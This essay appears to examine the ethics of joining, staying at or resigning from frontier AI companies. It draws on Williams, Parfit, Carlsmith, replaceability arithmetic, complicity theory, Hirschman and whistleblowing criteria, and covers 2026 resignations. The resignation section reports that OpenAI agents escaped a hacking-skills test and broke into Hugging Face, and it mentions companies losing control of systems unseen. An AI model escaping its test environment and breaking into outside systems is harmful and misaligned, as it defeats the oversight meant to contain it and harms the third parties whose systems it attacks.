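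Effective Ventures agreed to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate about $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. In 2023 the estate also asked the court to help it get records from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit that FTX had paid $6.5 million.

The moral case for returning FTX money was strongest for money that grantees had not yet spent. They could return it and be no worse off than if FTX had never existed. Keeping it because a dollar does more good in AI research than in a cryptocurrency trader's account would repeat the mistake of treating customers' deposits as available for the best cause. Money already spent on salaries is harder to judge, because a small organisation might have had to close to repay it, and its staff had done honest work for their pay. Such a grantee could reasonably have offered FTX's bankruptcy estate what it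 could afford.

The estate's payouts have since weakened the creditors' claim on grantees. Customers who missed the rise in cryptocurrency prices still have a grievance, but it is mainly against Bankman-Fried, who decided to take their money.

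## Taking a job at a company one believes is dangerous

The argument for earning to give depends on the assumption that the job itself does no serious harm. People who fear AI and still join a frontier AI company can't assume that, because they believe their employer may help cause a catastrophe. They join because they expect to do more from inside to prevent it, or think somebody else would do the work if they refused.

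### George the chemist

Bernard Williams's half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973) examines the thought that somebody else would do it anyway. In his example, George has just taken a PhD in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory researching chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older man isn't keen on the research either, but he points out that if George refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and will push the work along faster.

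A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total happiness they produce, would tell George to take the job because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive later. Williams concluded that this answer is wrong.

Williams objected that utilitarianism makes George answerable for the other chemist's zeal. If people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, George may refuse the weapons job if the other chemist is lazy but must take it if he is keen. Williams also objected that requiring George to take the job undermines his integrity, because his opposition to these weapons is one of his deepest commitments. Adding George's distress to the calculation doesn't answer this objection, since the work distresses him only because he thinks it is wrong.

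In Williams's other example, a traveller named Jim can save nineteen villagers from execution by shooting a twentieth himself. Williams supposed that the utilitarian was probably right to say Jim should shoot, so he did not think people should always refuse to take part in harm. He also asked how much it matters that Jim's villagers are real and present, not hypothetical, future or far away. The possible victims of AI are more like the possible victims of George's weapons, though somebody who expects disaster within five years may feel that their situation is closer to Jim's.

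George could only do harm in the laboratory, though at a slower pace, whereas a safety researcher at an AI company hopes to do some good there. If she has built her life around reducing the risk from AI, Williams's argument gives her no reason to refuse the job, since it may be her way of reducing that risk.

### Carlsmith's decision

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he led a team that studied how soon advanced AI might come and how dangerous it might be. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained why he was moving to a company that builds advanced AI. He would help write the document that sets out the character and behaviour Anthropic wants from its model, Claude.

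He thought the technology that companies like Anthropic, his new employer, were building had a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic had a serious chance of playing an important part in that. He believed nobody had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. In his view, the medical and economic benefits did not justify the risk, and the only viable defence of trying to build it was that somebody else would do it otherwise. He wrote that no company would be allowed to try in a wiser and better coordinated world.

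He went mainly because he thought he was unusually well suited to the work on Claude's document. He took seriously the objection that most of the danger comes from AI that disobeys its instructions, so better instructions won't help much. He answered that an AI could also cause a disaster by following its instructions, as when King Midas got what he wished for, and that the wording might affect how well training makes a model obey. He also wanted to see up close a process he had written about from a distance.

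Carlsmith believed, without much confidence, that Anthropic did more good than harm. A company at the frontier can study the most capable models, publish evidence of danger and give credible support to regulation. He felt worse about the industry when he pictured it without Anthropic, although he warned in a footnote that this comparison should include whatever Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He was also wary of any argument that relied on the company doing the right thing at a crippling cost to its business.

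He argued that even a harmful company could be the right place for a particular person. Employees usually strengthen whatever their organisation is already doing, so someone who joins a harmful one should expect to do harm. But he knew safety researchers whose own work seemed to him to do enough good to outweigh that harm.

He accepted that his move would add to the crowding of safety researchers into one company, and that people might read it as an endorsement. Under his agreement with Anthropic, the company had to approve what he published about his work there, but he could otherwise write freely in his own name. If he could not do the public writing he wanted, he would see that as a strong reason to leave. If he came to think that joining had been a mistake, he hoped he would admit it and go. He thought the most likely reason for leaving, though, was that he would find better work elsewhere.

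One reader called Carlsmith's essay a full justification for not working at Anthropic, written by someone who then concluded the opposite. Another answered that Carlsmith had simply weighed the same considerations differently. The second reader is right, since a person can consistently think that an industry should not exist and that it will be less dangerous with him in it. The essay is weaker on when to leave. Carlsmith wrote that Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race, but he doesn't name the conditions that would call for that, and a reader asked what they were.

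Another reader shared Holden Karnofsky's answer to a similar question, in which he spoke only for himself. Karnofsky would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If its intentions were unclear, he would ask what stopping would achieve, and whether governments and rivals would take it as a warning or laugh and carry on. Both men left the decision to their own future judgement, which years at the company might change.

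### The answer that is always no

Several software engineers have asked one writer whether to take such a job, and the writer always says no. In the writer's view, a frontier AI company mainly produces research that brings superhuman machines closer, and no company is on course to make them safe. Doing only safety work doesn't solve the problem, because much of that work helps the company sell its models and justify building bigger ones. One safety technique, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, made chatbots marketable. Carlsmith's document could also help sell models, since customers like a well-behaved Claude.

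The writer also doubts that insiders can do much in an emergency. Companies will probably show the most alarming results only to senior staff. A whistleblower can usually raise the alarm only once, and may wait too long for evidence that would convince outsiders. New employees are unlikely to slow a company down when its most reckless competitor sets the pace. And anyone good enough for such a company to hire can already do good research elsewhere, or help governments prepare rules for AI.

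A reader called this fatalism, arguing that if the companies have even a 20 per cent chance of building a superintelligence that does what people want, one employee who raised it to 20.01 per cent would have done something incredible. With eight billion people alive, that increase would save 800,000 lives in expectation.

Adding 0.01 percentage points would be a great deal for one person, but a 20 per cent chance of success doesn't show that one more employee can raise that chance at all. The figure isn't absurd as an average, since two thousand people who each added 0.01 points would account for the whole 20 per cent. But as with Salamon's eight lives per dollar, the next contribution may be worth much less than the average.

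Another reader asked what would be given up for the extra 0.01 points. Suppose that researchers at non-profits, given enough time, would have an 80 per cent chance of solving the problem themselves, and that either group's success would be enough. If the two chances are independent, the employee's gain matters only in the 20 per cent of cases where the non-profits fail, so it adds 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.002 points, to the overall chance of success. A fall in the non-profits' chance matters in the 80 per cent of cases where the companies fail, so a fall of 0.0025 points would cancel her gain.

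That is a very small loss. If the non-profits' chance would climb steadily from zero to 80 per cent over 20 years, she does net harm if she brings superintelligence forward by more than five and a half hours. If their chance would climb only to 10 per cent, the limit is about eight days. The 20 years and the 10 per cent are invented, but the comparison shows why the two sides find each other so unreasonable. The reader who defended the companies expected a solution to come from ordinary work on large models and thought theoretical approaches were bound to fail. The reader who asked about the downside suspected that the companies were only pretending to look for a solution.

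### Replaceability as a formula

Both sides also need to know what would happen if the employee turned the job down. A simple formula for her impact is

impact = what she does in the post − what her replacement would have done in it + what the replacement does elsewhere

The numbers in the table below are invented. Positive numbers stand for work that reduces the risk from AI, and negative numbers for work that adds to it. The capabilities researcher makes models more powerful. George's numbers are for the risk from weapons instead of AI.

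| Case | Does in the post | Replacement would have done | Replacement does elsewhere | Impact | Impact if the post would have stayed empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | 10 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Capabilities researcher, whose replacement leaves AI | −10 | −9 | 0 | −1 | −10 |
| Capabilities researcher, whose replacement joins a rival | −10 | −9 | −6 | −7 | −10 |
| George, if the keen chemist leaves weapons research | −6 | −9 | 0 | 3 | −6 |
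| George, if the keen chemist joins another laboratory | −6 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −6 |

If the company would otherwise have left the post empty, the runner-up does the same work elsewhere whether or not the candidate takes the job. The last two terms of the formula therefore drop out, and the whole effect of the job is attributable to the candidate.

A capabilities researcher who says "someone else would have done it" is nearly right if the person who would have been hired instead goes to work in a bank. But a good AI researcher who misses out on one job will probably take another at a competitor, and then most of the harm remains. The older chemist's argument has the same gap, because he never told George where the keen man would go if George took the job.

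The formula measures the effect of taking the job, which the safety researcher has to compare with what else she could do. Suppose she could have an impact of 8 at a non-profit. If the company would otherwise have hired somebody else, her impact there is only 7, and she should choose the non-profit. If the post would have stayed empty, her impact there is 10, and she should join the company. If she doesn't know which would have happened, her expected impact at the company is 10 minus 3 times the probability that it would have filled the post, which exceeds 8 only if that probability is below two-thirds.

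80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) rejects the excuse that someone else would do the harmful work anyway. A job offer is some evidence that the applicant would do the work better than the next person, and so would do more harm if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the companies are short of talent, so one more good applicant probably means more work gets done.

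If the companies are short of people, a safety researcher who joins does more good, and a capabilities researcher more harm, than if someone else could easily be hired. Many jobs involve both kinds of work, and a person in one of them can't assume she is hard to replace when estimating the good she does but easy to replace when estimating the harm.

### The hundred miners

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, showed why we should not use the simpler measure of giving each employee an equal share of whatever the company achieves. In his example, a hundred miners are trapped in a flooding shaft, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that will save them. I could be one of the four, or I could go elsewhere and save ten other people on my own. If I go, a fifth person will take my place on the platform.

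A hundred people live if I stay on the platform, and 110 live if I leave. I should leave, because the right measure is the difference my choice makes, which is nothing on the platform and ten elsewhere. Under the share measure, I would wrongly conclude that I should stay, because my share would be 25 people on the platform and only ten elsewhere.

The share measure can also undervalue a person. In a second version, all four of us are needed, nobody can take my place, and I could save fifty people elsewhere. I should stay, because the hundred will die if I leave, but the share measure favors leaving because my share on the platform is still only 25. A safety researcher on a team of four therefore can't work out what she contributes by dividing the team's results by four, since all of those results may depend on her, or none.

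When several people are each necessary for an outcome, their separate impacts add up to more than the total impact. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* gives the example of a debater who wins by two votes to one. The debater and the two judges who voted for him each made the difference between winning and losing. This overlap is harmless as long as nobody adds the three impacts together.

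But Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it harms nobody by itself. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither shooter changes the outcome, given what the other does, yet it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. Similarly, a thousand capabilities researchers could each have an impact near zero by the formula and still together build the system that causes a catastrophe.

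Parfit also described a case that supports the companies' side. X tricks a man into drinking poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can then save somebody else's life, but only in a way that kills the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Parfit thought Y should do it. X alone has harmed the man, because Y would not have killed him if X had not poisoned him. If Y would have killed him anyway, X and Y have harmed him together and both acted wrongly.

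A company that builds dangerous AI only because a rival will build it anyway can claim to be like the Y who saves a life, provided it does some comparable good and doesn't bring the disaster much closer. A company that would build it whatever its rivals did has no such defence. Carlsmith used a similar distinction to argue that Anthropic need not shut down on its own, because he thought some of its competitors would keep going no matter what anyone else did.

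### Risk without consent, and complicity

Complicity is moral responsibility for contributing to a wrong that others carry out, so an employee can be complicit only if the company is doing something wrong. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, argued that the leading AI companies are doing something wrong. He imagined a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Unlike the driver, the heads of AI companies have not asked the eight billion people whose lives they are risking.

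Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2 per cent risk of extinction for the sake of advanced AI. Häggström warned against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because the risks accumulate. If each release carried a 2 per cent risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

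Häggström thought the companies needed democratic consent from well-informed voters, in elections where AI risk was a central issue, and observed that nothing of the kind exists. He did not require everybody's individual consent, because if every person could veto a technology the way a patient can refuse an operation, no large project would ever go ahead. OpenAI's founders had distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI had distrusted OpenAI, so each could say that they were only responding to somebody worse. Häggström thought this partly explained what they do but did not excuse it.

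Carlsmith agreed that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. An employee who is trying to reduce that risk is like a mechanic who strengthens the taxi before the jump. Her work makes the passengers safer if the driver was going to jump anyway, but leaves them worse off if he jumps only because she has made it look safe.

Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people who intentionally take part in what a group does are accountable for it, however little difference their own part makes. One of his examples is the bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that the city would have burned even if any one crew had stayed behind, but an airman could not tell the survivors that he had nothing to do with it. On this view, being replaceable is no excuse, and even Carlsmith shares responsibility for what Claude does, since he joined to help make it.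 Kutz thought that some participants deserve more blame than others. Someone who took part reluctantly, or in a minor role, may owe the victims a different response from someone who gave the orders.

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), argued that a person's degree of complicity depends on how bad the main wrong is, how much her contribution helps it, what she knows, and whether she shares the wrongdoers' purpose. They also argued that contributing to a wrong can be right overall. In 1994, aid workers fed and treated Rwandan refugees in camps controlled by men who had carried out the genocide and who used the aid to strengthen their hold. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières left, while other agencies stayed because the refugees needed them.

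This account fits AI companies better than Kutz's, because it separates jobs that he would group together. A capabilities researcher contributes directly to the danger and shares the company's aim of building more powerful models. A security engineer who protects those models from theft contributes much less to the danger and may not share that aim. Both know what the company is doing, and if Häggström is right that it is wrong, both need a justification, though the security engineer has a much better one. But even she can't rely on her good intentions alone. The doctors who stayed in the camps could see the patients they were treating, while a safety researcher may never find out whether her work reduced the risk.

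### Pay, equity and friends

All these judgements depend on the applicant's estimates about herself, and she has strong reasons to want a particular answer. In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, a reader put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000 a year. The safety researcher in the table should choose the non-profit if the company would have hired somebody else, but she will reach the opposite conclusion if she overrates her work at the company by just two units.

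Much of the pay is equity, which loses value if the company slows down. A reader asked Carlsmith why he would accept any, when his job might one day require him to say that a model was unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that this was a conflict of interest. He decided to take the equity for now, partly to donate and partly for security, freedom in later career choices and his family. He planned to reconsider as he learned more about the job. He also wondered whether AI companies should pay their safety staff the same amount in cash, which would remove the conflict without making safety work less attractive than other jobs.

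An Anthropic employee who held equity said the equity had almost no effect on their decisions, and that they never noticed themselves thinking about it when they argued for something that would cost the company money. Someone replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee agreed that outsiders had no reason to take their word for it, but said other pressures seemed much stronger, including colleagues, a stable and prestigious job, and the pleasure of having inside knowledge.

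Giving the money away doesn't fully solve the problem. According to one comment, Anthropic adds three dollars for each dollar of equity that its early employees donate, on up to half of what they hold. An employee who pledged $1 million of shares could expect charities to receive $4 million. She would not profit personally from those shares, but if she cared about the charities, she would still have a strong reason to want the company to succeed, because the money for good causes would depend on a single firm, as it did with Bankman-Fried.

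Friends may influence a person's views more than money does, because people tend to believe what everyone around them believes. This affects pessimists too, as another reader pointed out. Somebody who spends all her time with critics of the companies may never hear a good argument for joining one. 80,000 Hours recommends that employees keep friends outside the company, so that not everyone they talk to depends on its success for an income, and that they keep enough savings to be able to quit.

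80,000 Hours discloses that Karnofsky co-founded its largest funder and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Connor Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the whole movement has grown too close to the AI companies. Such ties don't show that the advice is wrong, but they are a good reason to get a second opinion from someone without them.

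### How the career advice has changed

*Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, first published by 80,000 Hours in June 2023, listed as one advantage of these jobs that "many roles" had a high potential to reduce the risk. By August 2024 the article said "some roles". Koehler (2024) introduced the revision by explaining that events since the first version had made the organisation more concerned about working for these companies. OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, for alleged dishonesty and then lost the struggle that followed. Several senior safety researchers had resigned, and it had emerged that the company used financial incentives to stop departing staff from criticising it.

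The revised review's recommendation is "it's complicated". It describes some safety, security and policy posts as among the most useful jobs anywhere, even at a company that does harm overall. It advises against most other posts, including sales, fundraising and research that makes models more powerful, unless the applicant trusts the company's leaders enough to want the company to succeed. Its rule of thumb is to avoid work that mainly speeds up progress towards AI that would transform the world. The review allows exceptions, and reports that some people would never do such work while nobody has a plan to make the technology safe.

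Some of its readers wanted a stricter policy. *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board* argued that OpenAI had behaved badly enough, and publicly enough, that the movement should stop giving it free recruiting help. 80,000 Hours kept listing some safety and security jobs at OpenAI, reasoning that even if the company were reckless, the world would be better off if nobody stole its models.

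Since then, the organisation has grown more worried about AI. 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) announced in July that the board would no longer carry mid-career and senior posts in global health, animal welfare or climate change. The board's manager wrote that AI had advanced faster than expected that year and that the world was entering an "all-hands-on-deck situation". Junior posts in those fields stayed, mainly because they teach skills people could later use in work on AI.

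A newer page, 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, is for people who already work at a frontier AI company or expect to soon. It says they have rare influence that "may disappear soon". Its examples include OpenAI employees who stayed and won commitments from the company by raising concerns about its political activities. They also include people who left, such as Daniel Kokotajlo and Jade Leung, who is now chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, simply advised employees who put safety first to leave.

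## Resigning from AI companies in 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation was in line with Bengio's advice but came a month before it. On 8 September, Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic that day. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he was leaving the industry altogether. His post had 169 million views within a week.

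### "Jacob is correct"

*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprinted Coxon's whole post. Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also described what people inside the companies believed, which outsiders could not easily check. He wrote that they sincerely thought AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who chose sensible words for the press admitted in private that they were afraid. By his account, many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake. He said people at Anthropic had, but felt they had to reach superintelligence first because they thought nobody else would act responsibly.

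Coxon called this a "hubristic gamble" that no private company should launch. He was hopeful that American companies would agree to slow down together, because a recent incident had alarmed them. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broken into Hugging Face, where developers share models. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, which he thought might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

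In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, Forlini (2026) objected that the researcher had not told people what they should do about it. The researcher had little advice for the general public, but he was appealing mainly to other researchers. He asked them whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions.

Others doubted that Coxon knew enough. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) quotes the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that anyone could be so definite "after six weeks on the job". Coxon had moved to Anthropic in May, according to Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), a Chinese account of interviews that *New York* magazine published in October. But two senior people who still worked at Anthropic soon confirmed much of what Coxon had written.

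Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "Jacob is correct" and that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote in a personal capacity that the more senior the employee, the more worried they were. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, pointed out that researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but without this kind of public support from colleagues who stayed.

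Hubinger's figure was less unusual than it sounded. Machine learning researchers surveyed in 2022 typically put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5 per cent, and at 10 per cent when the question was about losing control of advanced AI. Outsiders learned more from his admission about the missing plan, because he is one of the people who would have to write it. He and Coxon agreed on the danger and on how badly prepared the company was. According to Stanciuc, Hubinger still thought the argument about worse competitors was a good enough reason to keep working there, and Coxon no longer did.

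### Where people went, and why

Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI systems. Coxon's post prompted him to explain why earlier than he had planned. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that even holding progress at its present pace could be a win, and that people could build the technical means to do it. He thought legal cover and political will were missing. Companies that agreed to restrain themselves together might break competition law, and he did not expect the public to find the political will while nobody outside the companies could see what was happening in them, since a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing.

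Benton therefore wanted companies to disclose how fast their models were improving, report near-misses as well as accidents, and let outsiders check whether they kept to adequate safety standards. He thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as the Hugging Face attack partly by luck. His new job at METR gives him less access than he had before, because an evaluator sees mainly what a company agrees to show. But his argument for moving holds even if METR finds nothing alarming, because he hopes to show that independent checks are possible, which would make it harder for companies to refuse them.

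Fear of extinction was only one reason people gave for leaving. *New York* interviewed eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind in different years. Some objected to military work. Pamela Mishkin, who had led economic research at OpenAI, was concerned about jobs. She thought people who worried about AI argued over present-day bias and eventual extinction, and neglected the economic shocks in between. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, left in 2024 and founded AVERI, which aims to audit the companies, because he didn't think they should evaluate themselves.

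Most of the eight had known about the dangers when they joined, and some had joined because of them, but they had since lost trust in the people in charge. Coxon decided to resign after a conversation with Anthropic's head of research about the coming year, in which some of those present no longer expected regulation or international cooperation to arrive in time. Daniel Kokotajlo said OpenAI's leaders were very good at listening to everybody, agreeing with them and then doing nothing. He described the companies as running up a moral debt, because they gathered power by building the technology they feared and promised to use that power for good later. Huxiu adds that they can put off repaying the debt as long as any competitor is still racing.

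David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for twelve of OpenAI's model releases, wrote in *The Atlantic* on 3 October that companies like OpenAI should run like nuclear power stations, where one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He and his colleagues had been too busy with each release to think about fundamental changes. His complaint would apply even if the chance of extinction were very small.

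### Bengio's appeal

Bengio (2026) addressed his letter of 8 October to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. He admitted that for years he had played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He did not condemn people who stayed, and granted that they had far more information and resources than outsiders. But he thought safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, partly because it could conflict with the companies' main goal of releasing the next model. He also rejected the two usual excuses, that China would otherwise get there first and that only one's own company could be trusted, because he thought no company and neither country was ready to build such systems safely.

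He could offer them an alternative at his non-profit, LawZero, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. He wrote that LawZero and groups like it were short of time, "and people like you", so the letter was partly a recruiting advertisement. Readers shouldn't dismiss it for that reason, but they should compare LawZero's chances with those of the job they would be giving up.

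The best case for staying is Carlsmith's earlier argument in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the good a person's own work does can outweigh what they add to the harm. Someone who stays for this reason may accept that safety staff aren't slowing the race and still think they make its result less dangerous. Hubinger could add that somebody has to find the plan that Anthropic lacks. Bengio's letter doesn't really answer these arguments. It is more persuasive for people whose work mainly helps ship the next model, and for people who stay because they hope to change the company's direction but have seen no sign that they can.

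### A letter to people who distrust their rivals

Much of the case for staying rests on the belief that others would do the work less carefully. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, examined how people at Anthropic come to believe this. Zarkesh joined the company in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team and quit in about August 2026. If employees think their company is more likely than its competitors to do good, they have an unselfish reason to keep it ahead, and compromises on safety start to look justified. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. It later aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and then to push towards AI that improves itself. It also removed a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions.

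Zarkesh thought this reasoning gave the staff a motive to think badly of OpenAI. If they judged their competitors more charitably, they would have less excuse for racing them and feel more uncomfortable about their own work. Jeff Wu, who worked at OpenAI for six years before joining and then leaving Anthropic, similarly told *New York* that OpenAI had reason to play down the worst risks, while Anthropic needed its rivals to be villains.

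A motive for believing something doesn't make it false, and OpenAI may well be less careful. Zarkesh's change of mind doesn't prove much by itself either, because it came during three months of conversations with people at other companies, safety researchers and journalists, who have biases of their own. But Zarkesh's practical point still holds. Companies can slow down together only if each trusts the others to some extent, because any agreement will leave room for judgement. OpenAI had recently published figures on how well its models predict text, which companies usually guard closely, and Zarkesh saw this as an olive branch. Zarkesh acknowledged in the letter that OpenAI might favour a measure that suited it, and that such figures are only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do.

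Zarkesh did not ask anyone to resign. The letter gave Anthropic great credit for bringing in external evaluators, delaying its next large training run and moving many researchers to safety work. It also described the company as extraordinarily well placed to influence the industry.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman set out the choice between leaving an organisation (exit) and complaining (voice). He had asked why Nigeria's railways stayed so bad when lorries were taking their customers. He concluded that competition had made the railways worse, because the customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, switched to lorries, while the state covered the lost income. Exit improves an organisation only if its managers feel the loss, and it weakens voice because the people most likely to speak up are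 often the first to leave.

An AI company that can easily replace its cautious staff is in the same position as the railways. Suppose 30 people in a research group of 100 would delay a release over a safety problem. If 20 of them resign and the company hires 20 who wouldn't, the cautious share falls from 30 per cent to 10, and the next person to raise a concern has far fewer allies. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI, where nearly half the staff who worked on long-term risks left within several months in 2024, by Kokotajlo's count in Fortune (2024). The company also loses people who remember why it adopted a safety rule and would notice if somebody quietly stopped following it.

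Managers listen to complaints partly because the people complaining might leave. The best AI researchers are so scarce that some have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), an OpenAI investor says that chief executives have to put safety first and accept regulation to keep these researchers. The threat of leaving is only believable if someone occasionally resigns, but each resignation leaves fewer people in the company who can make that threat.

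Hirschman's third term, loyalty, means an attachment that keeps members from leaving at the first disappointment and so gives them time to push for change. It can also trap them when their organisation harms everybody because, as Hirschman noticed, they do not escape the harm by leaving. An unhappy customer can buy another car, but a researcher who quits an AI company still lives in the world that its next model affects. As the organisation gets worse, its worried members have more reason to resign, but they also feel more strongly that they must stay to prevent something even worse.

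His example was the officials who disagreed with the Vietnam War but stayed in government. James Thomson, who had been one of them, recalled that President Johnson greeted one doubter with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Everyone knew what the man would say, so they could let him say it and carry on. Kokotajlo describes OpenAI's leaders in much the same way. People who wonder whether they have become the office doubter can write down what they would expect to change if anyone were listening, then check after six months.

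### What a resignation tells outsiders

Hubinger told the public about the danger as clearly as Coxon did, and he kept his job. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a senior employee's statement that the company had no plan for its central problem could lower the price. But his statement could not convey a judgement that the company will not change. Only leaving conveys that, and only if the person gave up something they valued and says what they had hoped for.

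Many resignations don't meet these conditions. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, left with a letter warning that the world was "in peril". Landymore, in *Doom and Gloom*, called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics". CNN (2026) counted Sharma among a wave of people who raised the alarm while leaving AI companies that month. Another was a researcher who feared that OpenAI's technology could manipulate its users, which is a specific harm that others could investigate. Readers of Sharma's letter learned mainly that a well-informed person was unhappy.

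The number of resignations also matters. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees. When all is well, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of resigning with a public warning in any year, since every large group includes some unusually anxious people. When something is badly wrong, the chance is 5 in 1,000. Outsiders should expect two such resignations in a good year and ten in a bad one. The chance of at least one in a good year is 86 per cent, so outsiders learn almost nothing from hearing that somebody has quit. If they know there was exactly one, they should be reassured, because that is about 600 times as likely in a good year as in a bad one. Five resignations are about equally likely in either kind of year, and six or more suggest that something is badly wrong.

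The numbers are invented, and real employees influence one another. But most people who read a viral letter never ask how many of the writer's colleagues disagreed, or agreed but stayed. Hubinger and Marks supplied some of that information, so their replies are at least as useful as the resignation itself.

### When may an employee go public, and when must they?

Richard De George, a philosopher of business, proposed the best-known conditions for whistleblowing. He was thinking of the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. In his account, an employee may go public if three things are true:

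1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. The employee has told their immediate superior about the danger.
3. The superior did nothing effective, and the employee has tried the other channels inside the company, up to the board if necessary.

They must go public if two more are true:

4. They have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
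5. They have good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change, and that the chance of this is worth the risk to themselves.

Critics dispute whether AI meets the first condition. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the danger of extinction a story that the industry itself has imposed. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, thinks the apocalypse argument distracts from data centres and AI weapons. An employee who objects to military work can meet De George's condition more easily than Coxon can, since the harm is already visible. But requiring certainty would be odd. An engineer who thought a car had a one in ten chance of killing everyone in town would not have to wait for proof before speaking out. If a considerable chance of terrible harm counts as serious, Coxon had permission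 to speak.

The second and third conditions hardly fit Coxon's case, because he had nothing to report that his superiors didn't know. Anthropic's staff write essays to one another about these dangers, and the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all said that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. Coxon reported how frightened people were and how little they expected from governments, but he disclosed no secret documents, so his account is closer to testimony than to ordinary whistleblowing.

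He had no duty to speak under De George's account, because he could not meet the fourth condition. No document could convince an impartial observer that a machine nobody has built will kill everyone. Documents can prove that a company broke its own safety policy, hid an incident or told regulators that a test went well when it didn't. A safety researcher who finds such proof and cannot get the company to act may well be required to go public, but someone whose only evidence is their own probability estimate is not, however high the estimate.

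Waiting for proof is risky when the harm would be permanent, because nobody could learn from an extinction the way the Pinto's engineers could learn from the first fires. One answer is to require less evidence for a report to a regulator than for a public warning. A mistaken report wastes some officials' time, but a mistaken public warning can harm colleagues and make people less likely to believe the next one. An employee with a reasonable suspicion could therefore go to a regulator early, and go to the press only with better evidence or after the regulator has failed to act.

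Michael Davis argued in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) that De George had based the duty on the wrong grounds. Whistleblowers seldom prevent the harm, so a theory that depends on preventing it would excuse nearly all of them. Davis thought people must speak when their own work contributes to a serious wrong and would continue to do so if they kept quiet. This gives a pretraining researcher, who makes the models more powerful, a stronger duty to speak than a member of the safety team. Resigning in silence might also not have been enough if Coxon's earlier work would continue to contribute to the wrong.

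### The price of speaking

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because, as he told the New York Post (2024), he had "lost hope that they would act responsibly". The company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although The New York Times put his share at about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. In May, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported on the terms, which also forbade people to mention that the agreement existed. OpenAI then promised not to take back anyone's vested equity, and Kokotajlo kept his.

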